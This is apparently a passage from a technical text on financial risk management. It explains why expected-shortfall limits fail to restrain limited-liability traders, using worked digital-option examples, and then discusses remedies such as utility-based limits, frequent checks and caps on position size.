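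In *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, Armstrong and Brigo (2019) study a trader with limited liability, who keeps the profits but doesn't bear the losses. They prove that a limit based on a coherent risk measure ρ fails to restrain this trader exactly when the market contains what they call a ρ-arbitrage, a contract that costs nothing, has no measured risk and has some chance of a gain. They blame positive homogeneity, since doubling a position with zero measured risk leaves the measured risk at zero. The proof assumes that traders can buy unlimited amounts without moving the price.

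Their earlier paper considers a wider group of traders. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, study traders whose utility is concave for gains and convex for losses. Kahneman and Tversky observed such S-shaped preferences in people, but they can also be rational for a trader who can lose no more than a job and a reputation. The proof needs three further assumptions:

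- The trader's dislike of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself, for example with its square root.
- The market is complete, so the trader can buy or sell any payoff.
- In the worst states, the price of a payoff relative to its probability has no upper limit.

Under these assumptions, the digital options from the previous section get round any expected-shortfall limit at the final date. They pay k in nearly all states and lose a huge amount in the worst states, which have total probability a. The trader makes the loss just large enough for the CVaR to meet its limit c exactly:

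$$\text{loss}=\frac{(\alpha-a)\,k-\alpha c}{a}.$$

With α = 0.05, c = −10 and k = 100, the loss is 5,400 if a is 0.001 and about 5.5 million if a is one in a million. Under square-root utility, the first loss lowers expected utility by 0.07 and the second by only 0.002, while the gain of 100 adds about 10 in both cases. By reducing a, the trader can bring expected utility arbitrarily close to the utility of a certain gain of 100. The same is possible for any k, because selling the payoff in the worst states pays for the rest.

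The last step is the least realistic. At α = 0.05, it requires states whose price is roughly 20 times their probability. In the lognormal market from the previous section, with κ√T = 0.4, the states that could fund the gain of 100 have a total probability of about one in ten trillion. The trader would have to promise to pay about 55 trillion if any of them occurred, and nobody would buy that promise. Armstrong and Brigo describe complete markets as an idealisation and expect the infinitely bad results in their model to be only very bad in practice.

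Armstrong and Brigo (2019) test how much the result depends on a complete market. If traders can buy only assets with jointly normal returns, a 1% expected-shortfall limit fails only if the best available return above the risk-free rate is more than 2.665 times its standard deviation. They consider such a high ratio unrealistic for periods of a year or less. For options on the S&P 500, the result depends heavily on the risk manager's probability model. With some plausible fat-tailed models, the limit fails even at very low levels. This is stronger evidence than the complete-market theorem because these options exist. However, the calculation still ignores the effect of large trades on prices.

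The objection also applies to maximising CVaR. If the possible loss on each contract were 40 instead of 49, the contract's CVaR would be 0.18, and an agent maximising CVaR would buy as many as it could. An agent maximising entropic risk with β = 0.001 would stop at about 78 contracts, because the penalty for the loss grows faster than the stake.

### What does restrain such a trader

Armstrong and Brigo propose a remedy that works for the same reason. The risk manager limits expected utility, using a concave function that penalises losses more than proportionally, such as by the square of the loss. In the example above, the expected penalty rises from about 29,000 when a is 0.001 to 30 million when a is one in a million, so the trader can no longer get around the limit by making the loss rarer and larger. For a market with finitely many instruments, Armstrong and Brigo prove that such a limit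 fails only if there is a true arbitrage, which offers a free chance of profit with no chance of loss. However, the risk manager has to choose and defend a utility function, which is harder to explain to a trader than a limit in euros.

Frequent checks can also work. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, apply the short-window checks from the previous section continuously to a trader who can hold only shares and cash. Without interest, the expected-shortfall limit restrains the trader exactly when

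$$\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}<\frac{e(\alpha)}{\sqrt{\Delta}},$$

where μ and σ are the stock's expected return and volatility, Δ is the length of the window in years, and e(α) is the expected shortfall of a standard normal loss.

In their example, the left side of the condition is 0.6 and the right side is 7.7, so the limit works by a wide margin. An expected-shortfall limit of 1 keeps the trader's position below about 4.7. The size of the limit doesn't affect whether the condition holds, but it does affect how much damage the trader can do. For a trader who starts with 1, Armstrong and colleagues find that a small limit benefits a risk-averse manager, while one above about 1.3 leaves the manager worse off than if nobody had traded.

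Even this protection can fail if the trader can also trade derivatives. Armstrong and colleagues argue that such a trader can reach any level of utility, while meeting the expected-shortfall limit at every moment, by repeatedly replacing one risky digital option with another. Limiting the size of share positions does not remove the need to limit what the trader may sell.

### Losses missing from the model

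No choice of objective protects against a loss that the agent doesn't know is possible. With CVaR, the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so an outcome with zero probability stays at zero. EVaR, as Hau and colleagues define it, also requires the adversary to leave zero probabilities at zero. An agent that has never seen the gamble lose, and trusts its records, will accept it whether it maximises a quantile, the mean, CVaR or entropic risk. A hard floor fails too, because the agent thinks the gamble can't take it below the floor.

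A cap on the stake can limit losses even when the agent's probabilities are wrong. A trader who may hold no more than 4.7 in shares, and may not sell options or sell shares short, can't lose more than 4.7 on them, even if the trader's model leaves out crashes. But whoever sets the cap still has to know the largest loss each kind of position can cause.
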